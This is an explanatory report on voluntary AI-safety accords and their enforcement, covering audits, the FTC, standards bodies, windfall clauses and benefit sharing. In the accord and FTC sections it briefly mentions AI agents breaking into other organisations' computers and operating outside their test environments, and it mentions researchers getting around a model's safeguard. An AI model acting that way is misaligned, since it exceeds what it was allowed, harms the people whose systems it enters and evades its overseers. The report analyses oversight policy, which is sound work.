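| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
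| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The external auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if those controls worked as designed. In Seoul, companies promised to set a level of risk at which they would withhold a model, but none of the four layers includes one.

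It is also unclear how firmly the companies have committed themselves. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight and presents its four layers as steps companies "should" adopt. But its closing lines state more firmly that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. Another line allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord has no participation threshold.

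Critics focused on the missing definitions and penalties. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky points out that terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are undefined and have no proposed measure. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects that companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for a breach. The psychologist Gary Marcus adds that the accord does not include anything about slowing development, which some of its signatories had called for two weeks earlier.

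### What the December dates add

With a deadline, others can tell when a company has broken its promise. Before December, a signatory without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, but from January 2027 journalists, investors and regulators can ask who the auditor is. Because the date is shared, companies also need not worry about taking on the cost months before their rivals. The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks seems to have had some similar effect.

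Even with a deadline, the accord sets no penalty, so a company in the six-developer game would gain by cheating even if everyone noticed. Any penalty has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, a customer or a newspaper.

The deadlines also don't specify how thorough an audit must be. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December and give it only a few days with one model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will presumably examine.

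Eastland reports that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had committed to independent evaluators before the accord. For those two, the December deadline mostly adds a date to an existing plan. It could change more at a company that had made no such commitment.

The board review has the weakest wording. The companies "will aim to" hold it by 31 January, whereas they "committed" to having minimum standards by the same date. A company whose committee first meets in March could still say that it had aimed for January.

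### Whether consumer-protection law can enforce the accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, may be able to provide the missing penalty. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the accord. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* made the same case about the 2023 promises, which senior people from each company had publicly affirmed at the White House. The FTC can challenge such statements if they turn out to be false or misleading to consumers.

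The test for deception comes from the FTC's 1983 policy statement. According to The National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*, the FTC must show that something the company said, did or left out would probably mislead reasonable consumers in that situation, to their disadvantage. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. Half-truths and implied claims can count, as can claims that mislead only a significant minority of consumers.

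The signatories have made materiality easier for the FTC to prove. The accord refers to developing AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. A company that offers its safety controls as a reason to trust its product would have trouble arguing later that customers did not care about those controls.

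Showing that a statement was misleading would be harder, and the difficulty would depend largely on how specific the statement was. Suppose a company tells its customers in February 2027 that it complies with the accord, but has never hired an auditor. The claim is false, and the FTC can prove it from the company's contracts. Suppose instead that the company has an auditor but has weak controls and calls them "robust". The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers understood "robust" to mean something specific, and that the controls fell short of it. The December dates therefore help a regulator most with the parts of the accord that are easiest to fulfil.

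Deception law protects people who heard a promise and relied on it, but when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may never have been a customer of the developer. The FTC could allege an unfair practice instead, but Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, has argued that this requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. In the Hugging Face case, a legal non-profit and a law firm sued OpenAI under a Californian computer-fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such a suit challenges the conduct itself, so it does not depend on any promise.

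The usual remedy in a deception case is a consent order, a settlement in which the company agrees to stop the practice and often to accept outside monitoring. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can seek civil penalties if the company later violates the order. So an AI developer would probably face legal fees, some embarrassment and years of supervision for its first broken promise. Supervision might still matter, because it could turn a vague promise about audits into specific duties enforceable by fines.

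An agency can also withdraw a consent order when its policy changes. The FTC had a consent order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented from the order as a commissioner, and after he became chair the FTC vacated it as an undue burden on AI innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the FTC to review existing orders for such burdens. However, Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for allegedly false claims about them. A false claim to comply with the accord would fit the cases it still brings.

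The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, which is some sign that it is willing to act. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly covers controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. Trump has been less encouraging. When asked after the signing about misuse of AI, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it but, as Duball notes, did not mention the FTC.

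State attorneys general may be the more consistent enforcers. Kelley Drye says the states have virtually identical powers under their own consumer-protection laws, and they do not need the White House to share their priorities.

### Matched pledges on evaluators

Two and a half weeks before the accord, Amodei promised that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and made the same commitment. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to doing the same.

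This was looser than a conditional commitment, since Anthropic did not wait for anyone else and OpenAI's promise did not formally depend on Anthropic keeping its own. Still, once OpenAI had matched the pledge, neither company had to fear that the other would avoid the burden. Matching was probably easy because an evaluator disrupts a company much less than a pause in development. According to Nautilus, Amodei thought it would be most effective to go beyond matched promises and regulate every American frontier developer, requiring transparency, outside audits and permanent embedded evaluators.

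Embedded evaluators could reduce the secrecy that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They could observe training that an auditor who visits once a year would mostly miss. But unless the evaluators may report serious problems to someone outside the company, other developers will remain as uncertain as before.

The accord extended a weaker version of the idea to all six signatories. It is weaker because a company may choose either an "auditor or evaluator" and does not have to give anyone a permanent place inside the company. Eastland sees even this as a change of position for the administration. Officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. That distrust could influence which auditors the companies choose.

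### Demis Hassabis's plan for a testing body

The plan for a separate standards body came from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed how serious this was but had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation for which it said there were no rules.

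In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to make such decisions more predictable. According to TechCentral, it would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA and the government oversees it. The proposed body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

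The plan has two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily give the body access to a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule would apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer published the weights, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

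The second stage has much stronger incentives than the first, because access to the American market can be withheld and is worth far more to most frontier developers than the cost of a test. In the voluntary stage, a developer that shares its model early may lose up to a month to a rival that does not. Hassabis hopes that prestige will make up for this, because being tested signals that a company is at the frontier. A company might also volunteer hoping to avoid another sudden order like the one in June, but passing the tests would not guarantee that, because the plan would leave the government's export-control powers in place.

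Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage can do much. He says international standards bodies in banking and money laundering worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Under a voluntary system, in his words, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". FINRA's example supports his point, since federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, whereas AI developers could decline to join the AI standards body in the first stage of Hassabis's plan.

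The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, though Musk only called it a good starting point for discussion. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. The White House has shown little enthusiasm for either approach. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no AI equivalent of the agency that approves medicines. TechCentral points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Barring an untested model from the American market would do little to stop people elsewhere from using it, especially if its developer had already published the weights.

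### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still being planned in late September.

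The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They then decided to go ahead without government backing. The planned standards body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are unknown.

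Without the government, the body has no obvious route to the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan, because three competitors have no authority to bar an untested model from the American market. The body also has only three members, and in the six-developer game it takes at least four for members to recover their costs. The real costs may be very different, but Meta, xAI and others would still benefit from safer models without paying for them.

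Certification could give outsiders a reason to join. If large customers or insurers began to insist on audits by certified auditors, a developer without such an audit would lose business. Certification would also fill a gap in the accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. But the accord's signatories have to hire their auditors by 31 December, and a body that launches around then could hardly have certified any in time.

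### Antitrust limits on joint safety rules

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If six AI developers agree to delay their next models, customers get fewer products and less competition, as they do when a cartel restricts output. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

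The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Competitors can usually publish a shared method for testing models with little risk, particularly if anyone may use it. Requiring members to use only certified auditors could be riskier if it shut out rivals. A joint promise to limit training or postpone releases carries the most risk, but it would also do the most to end a race. The accord avoids the problem because each company adopts its own controls and none agrees to slow down. Antitrust law may be one reason the accord is so modest, although Trump's opposition to a slowdown would be enough to explain it.

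AI companies have asked for antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. FTC Chair Ferguson doubts their sincerity because they are also asking for more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His suspicion is reasonable, since a company that wanted to weaken competition would ask for the same exemption. But a developer willing to slow down if its rivals did would also have reason to make both requests, because it needs either a law that slows everyone or permission to make an agreement with its rivals.

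A law requiring every developer to wait for a test result would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would comply separately and would not need an agreement with the others. Congress could instead write a narrow antitrust exemption that covers agreements on safety limits but not on prices or customers, ideally with a public agency reviewing each agreement before it takes effect.

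### Who should write the rules

The practical case for industry rules rests on expertise, funding and speed. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand these models. Large-scale testing requires expensive computing power, so Hassabis argues that most of the funding would have to come from industry. Companies can also revise a testing standard faster than Congress can amend a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had already helped make an earlier House report's AI proposals obsolete.

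Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them and deciding who gets to take part. Such rules could protect incumbents, for example through compliance costs. If meeting a standard costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million.

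Hassabis's exemption for start-ups answers part of this. It helps less once a smaller company builds a model good enough to threaten the incumbents, because the company then loses the exemption. Much would depend on who decides which models count as frontier. Under the original plan, a board with an independent majority and government backing would have some claim to decide that fairly. The charge of self-interest is harder to answer now that three of the largest developers plan to proceed without government oversight.

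Critics also worry that the companies will write rules that are too weak. A weak rule can still shut out competitors. For example, an audit could require hundreds of pages of documents, which a small company would struggle to produce, and still let a large company release almost anything.

The signatories disagree about whether law should follow. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and that Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Ferguson says that it is too early for new laws, and that if existing ones prove insufficient, Congress should not listen only to incumbents about how they would like to be regulated.

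Members of both parties have drafted bills, some of which would make companies disclose more about how their systems work and what safeguards they use. At the time of the signing, Arab News reported that Congress was almost certain not to pass any of them before the November elections. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Johnson described consensus as elusive. Voters may push for legislation. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten preferred candidates who back stricter guardrails.

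If Congress codifies the accord, the auditor and the board committee would be the easiest parts to write into law, because a statute can require both without defining "robust". Such a law would bind companies that never signed. It would not necessarily stop a release, since signatories promise to fix the problems their auditors find but not to hold a model back until those problems are fixed.

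## Promises by AI companies to share their profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed proposal for a profit-sharing promise by AI companies. Unlike the pledges described so far, the clause would oblige a company that signs it to donate part of its profits if they ever reach a level that no company has earned before. Nobody yet knows which company, if any, will reach that level, so each signatory gives up only a small chance of keeping a very large sum.

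### A trigger tied to world output

The clause is based on a company's annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A fixed dollar trigger could turn out far too low if AI made the whole economy much bigger. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above about 1 per cent of world product as a windfall and offer the rates below as an illustration. As with income tax bands, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. The dollar amounts assume a world product of $120 trillion, close to recent International Monetary Fund estimates.

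| Profit as a share of world product | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that made a profit of $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2 per cent of world product, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the remaining $1.2 trillion. It would owe $250.8 billion in total, a little over 10 per cent of its profit.

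The 1 per cent band is mainly meant to get companies used to paying. A company that has already paid would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose estimated profits reached that band. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made more than $150 billion before tax in 2025, so it would already owe a few hundred million dollars if it had signed. The 20 per cent band starts at more than seven times that profit.

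### Whether directors may sign it

The company would make its promise to a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up charitable programmes, the agreement is an ordinary contract. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return, though California and New York require that someone has acted on the promise. Either way, the distributor could sue if the company refused to pay.

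Directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, and giving away $250 billion might breach it. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts usually defer to directors on charitable gifts but expect the gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions, 10 per cent of taxable income, as a guide. A large windfall payment would exceed that limit, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead consider the clause's expected cost on the day the directors signed it.

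The report compares these promises to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The whole company was valued at only $100 million earlier that year, so the grant was probably reasonable at the time, even though it looks excessive in hindsight.

To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year under the pledge. After discounting for the delay and the odds, they put the expected cost at $649 million, more than the $414 million that the most generous corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the usual way to apply a 10 per cent discount rate, gives about $1.08 billion. A very large company could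 justify either amount.

Signing is much harder to justify to shareholders if the windfall looks closer. If a company had a 10 per cent chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year, starting in ten years, signing would cost its shareholders about $106 billion in today's money under the illustrative rates. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). OpenAI's directors would have trouble showing that the main benefits O'Keefe and colleagues list, which are goodwill, easier recruitment and friendlier politicians, were worth a sum like $106 billion.

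Companies find the clause easiest to sign when they least expect to owe anything under it. O'Keefe and colleagues more or less accept this. They call the project time-sensitive and point out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

### A model of the clause in an AI race

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause to spread wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether it could also make an AI race safer. They start from a race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each firm has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster leaves every firm with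 nothing.

In the model, enmity is a number for how much a firm minds losing. At 0, a firm is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

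With a windfall clause, the winner gives a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Firms may dislike this too, and *d* measures that dislike on the same scale as enmity. The clause has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*). When *d* is low, a losing firm still gets something it values from the winner's donations. Losing is then less bad, so firms take fewer risks to avoid it.

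Here is the same race with *d* at 0.2, so firms value a dollar given away at 80 per cent of a dollar kept.

| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 56% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 28% | 0.65 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.87 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging about two thirds of the prize, because it no longer risks losing everything in a disaster. But a 10 per cent pledge, roughly what the illustrative rates would take from the company earning $2.4 trillion, hardly makes the race safer. Even a company that earned the entire world product would give up only 47 per cent under those rates. A clause strong enough to stop a race would have to be much more demanding than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

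In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, as in the six-developer game with a threshold of six. Each firm therefore compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has. In the main example, two firms must decide before they know who is ahead, and both gain from pledging the entire prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms are willing to sign at higher values of *d* when the race is more dangerous, whether because there are more competitors, their capabilities are likely to be closer together, or enmity is greater.

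Barrett reached nearly the opposite conclusion about treaties, mostly because the states in his model have to enforce their promises themselves, whereas Bova and colleagues assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues do check whether firms would want to cancel the clause partway through the race, once it is clear who is ahead, and find that firms rarely would. But a leader would often like to weaken the clause, and one so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway has no reason to sign at that stage. The check also doesn't cover the period after a firm has won, when the temptation to cancel is greatest. A winner that has avoided disaster already has the safety benefit and can only lose by paying.

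The result depends even more on firms caring where the money goes. If a company puts no value on what it gives away, *d* is 1 and enmity stays the same, whatever share the company pledges. The clause then costs the winner money without making anyone safer. This fairly describes a company that cares only about its shareholders' returns, though many AI developers say they care about more than that.

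The model also has only one winner, and no firm in it can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company that expects to earn a windfall from AI safely, or to share the market with several others, has much less to gain from signing. A single refusal, from a developer in China or anywhere else, would cancel the clause.

### Ways out of the clause

A company might try to move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed. This is probably the easiest loophole to close, because the clause can cover the whole corporate group, including the parent, and count profits wherever the group earns them. Selling the valuable AI to an outside company would not help much either, because the sale price would count as profit and the seller would owe a share of it.

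O'Keefe and colleagues do not address the possibility that researchers, rather than assets, might leave a company that has signed the clause. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. If researchers left a signatory to start a new company, the clause would not bind that company. A promise that bound their future employers would be hard to write and probably harder to enforce.

Later shareholders might sue to stop the payments. According to the report, a Delaware court would probably refuse, because blocking the payments would harm recipients who had done nothing wrong. Relying only on the courts would be a mistake, however, because the two parties to a contract can usually change it by agreement. A distributor that depends on the company for its funding or its board members might agree to accept far too little.

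Investors can also choose to invest in a rival that has not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor shares instead of cash and letting the company sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. This would help the company raise money, but the new investors' claim would come before the public's. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives turn out to be unavoidable.

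A company rich enough to owe hundreds of billions of dollars might also be able to overwhelm or corrupt the legal system. The suggested protections, which assume that the courts still work, include making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the report, said work on these ideas would continue with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause since then.

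### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI made a profit-sharing promise in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit that controlled the company. If an investor had put in $10 million and the stake had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received the other $4 billion.

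OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Without the cap, the investor in the example keeps the whole $5 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It also received about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

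The Foundation's shares are valuable even if no investor ever gets close to a hundredfold return. A quarter of a company worth $1.25 trillion would be worth more than $300 billion, though later share sales dilute the Foundation's stake. But the Foundation gave up its claim to most of the money in the extreme case that the cap was meant for.

Altman said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong ones. Investors were also pressing for the change. SoftBank, for instance, had made part of a planned investment depend on the restructuring. OpenAI was competing for money with rivals whose investors faced no cap, which is the problem O'Keefe and colleagues had worried about.

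The cap was also easier to remove than a contract with an independent distributor would have been. The non-profit was entitled to the excess profits, but its board also ran the company that needed the investors' money. Although the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the deal, an outside body with its own lawyers might have demanded a higher price. Like Anthropic's pause pledge, the promise was dropped before anything had triggered it.

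### Five per cent of every leading developer

In July 2026 The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. Sam Altman and his colleagues suggested that each leading American developer put the same share of its equity into a public fund. Their model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents dividends. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the companies would donate the shares, possibly as little as 1 per cent of their equity, so taxpayers would not have to buy them.

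Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. At the November valuation, it would be worth $62.5 billion.

If only OpenAI gave up 5 per cent, Anthropic, Google and Meta could benefit from any improvement in the public's view of AI without giving up anything. But some of the political goodwill would go only to OpenAI, so it might have reason to act even if the others refused. The reports describe a common arrangement but give no participation threshold, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would go ahead by itself.

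It is also unclear whether any rival would agree. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* cites a source who said that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Trump has called government ownership of AI companies "a beautiful thing", and his administration already has a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own closer to half of each AI company. Talks on OpenAI's proposal were last reported in July to be early and "conceptual", and a deal might need an act of Congress.

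A gift of shares avoids most of the problems with the windfall clause. The company gives up the value immediately, so it cannot try to escape the promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Moving profits between parts of the company would also matter less, because the fund would own a share of the whole company. The fund would still need protection against dilution and against assets leaving the group.

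The gift would give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. If officials delayed a dangerous model and this cut OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the fund would lose about $6 billion. The Irish Times describes the offer as partly an attempt to clear political obstacles, and O'Keefe and colleagues' report describes a precedent. In 1946 a Belgian mining company that had made a fortune from uranium for the atomic bomb offered money for social welfare in the Congo, where it feared nationalisation. The colonial governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

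### Dividends and founders' pledges

Anthropic has also proposed a public wealth fund that would pay its returns to citizens and a "digital dividend" that would give them a share of AI-driven wealth through government-funded payments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (2026). Both are recommendations for government action. Anthropic would contribute along with other taxpayers if a tax funded the dividend, but neither proposal, as reported, commits the company to give up a particular share of its profits or equity.

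Anthropic's founders have made a more definite promise. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate more than half of their fortunes. It is not legally binding, but a separate scheme for entrepreneurs, the Founders Pledge, binds its members to donate a chosen percentage of what they make from selling their shares.

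Personal pledges could raise a great deal of money without putting a company at a disadvantage, because other investors lose nothing. But this also means that the pledges reach only a small part of the company's value. The News International's *OpenAI gets massive funding* reports that some investors value Anthropic's planned stock market listing at about $1.5 trillion. Under an 80 per cent pledge, a founder with 1 per cent of a company worth that much would give away $12 billion of a $15 billion stake, while the owners of the other 99 per cent would owe nothing.

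### Who would receive the money

| Promise | Who pays | Who receives | What stops the payer from backing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Each company that signs | People anywhere, through a distributor | The distributor can sue |
| OpenAI's former cap | Investors above the limit | OpenAI's non-profit | Very little once the non-profit agreed to a trade |
| 5 per cent equity fund | Leading American developers | The American public | The fund already holds the shares |
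| Digital dividend | The government | Its citizens | Voters, if they punish cuts |
| Founders' pledges | Individual founders | Causes the founders choose | Mostly reputation |

At current values, the equity fund would pay each person little. Five per cent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $137 billion. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of that each year, roughly 340 million Americans would each get about $16 a year. Spread over the whole world, the payout would be less than 70 cents a person. The windfall clause in the $2.4 trillion example would pay about $30 a year to everyone alive, or much more to the poorest if the distributor concentrated on them.

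A national fund leaves out people in other countries, even though they also buy AI products and may lose work to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues favour a global distribution, partly because money does more good in poorer countries, but they leave open whether to divide it by country, population or need. An international fund is possible, since one already takes payments from companies that use genetic data. Governments could also share something other than money, such as access to the models.

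Taxes have the same national bias, because governments mostly spend the revenue at home, but they also bind companies that would never sign a voluntary clause. An earlier, shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests releasing a company from its promise if the clause and its taxes together became too heavy. That could let one rich country take most of the windfall by taxing it first. The 2020 report's partial answer is to let an independent body decide whether a tax is broad and legitimate enough to replace the clause. The company's home government would have a reason to disagree with that body, since the money would otherwise go to its own voters.

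## Proposals to trade access to AI for safety standards

Governments could share AI technology, rather than the profits from it, with countries that adopt safety standards. The countries that lead the field would provide AI models, computing power or money. They could withhold this access from countries that don't adopt the standards, which makes it an excludable benefit.

### What suppliers could offer

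*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three forms of sharing. A supplier can share the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and training methods. It can give access to finished systems, either on the developer's servers or by publishing a model's weights. It can also share money from company profits or taxes.

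Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives for benefit sharing, which favour different forms of it. Someone who mainly wants poorer countries to grow richer may be content with sharing money, or applications for clinics and schools. A country that wants control over its own technology needs chips and engineers, because a model on someone else's servers leaves it dependent. A powerful state that wants influence has reason to prefer sharing access it can withdraw. Dennis and colleagues warn that such a state could use benefit sharing to push weaker countries into policies against their own interests.

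The value of joining a club that trades AI access for safety standards depends on what countries can get without joining. According to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already available in most countries. If a country can buy nine tenths of what it wants on the open market, membership adds only the remaining tenth. A club can make membership more valuable by reserving better access for members or by taking away access that outsiders have now.

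Access is also least valuable to the countries whose restraint matters most. In January 2025, the countries with frontier AI companies were primarily the United States and China, which already have advanced AI. Most other countries would gladly promise to regulate frontier developers in exchange for access, but the promise would change little because they have no such developers.

Smaller countries can still offer to enforce export controls on chips, protect model weights from theft and refuse to host developers fleeing stricter rules elsewhere. These duties are burdensome, so a club that wants smaller countries to accept them has to offer something in return.

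### Four designs

In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an organisation that certifies countries. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by O'Keefe, a co-author of the windfall clause, suggested a coalition of governments. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

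| Design | Who decides | What members receive | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | A US-led body of governments, technical experts and others | AI technology, of no specified kind | Access to that technology |
| Trager's certification | An international organisation certifies countries, and each government regulates its own developers | Trade with other certified countries | Markets for goods made with AI, and supplies of specialised chips |
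| Chips for Peace | A coalition that the United States and its allies would lead | A share of the benefits of safe frontier AI | Chips and other inputs that could help them undercut members |
| Oxford framework, by Adan and colleagues | Whoever adopts its mechanisms | Money, technology and training | Limits apply to dangerous capabilities more than to non-members |

Altman's forum would set standards, assess the risks of AI and restrain the commercial pressures that lead developers to race. As reported, the plan doesn't specify who would judge whether a country had followed the rules, or which models it would lose access to if it hadn't. OpenAI also earns money by selling access, so it would lose customers if the forum excluded countries. That would give it some reason to favour lenient rules.

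The idea grew out of a G7 summit in June, where Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" in regulating AI. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that companies have a business interest in one set of rules for a large market. It recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them, as financial bodies enforce their own standards by blacklisting countries.

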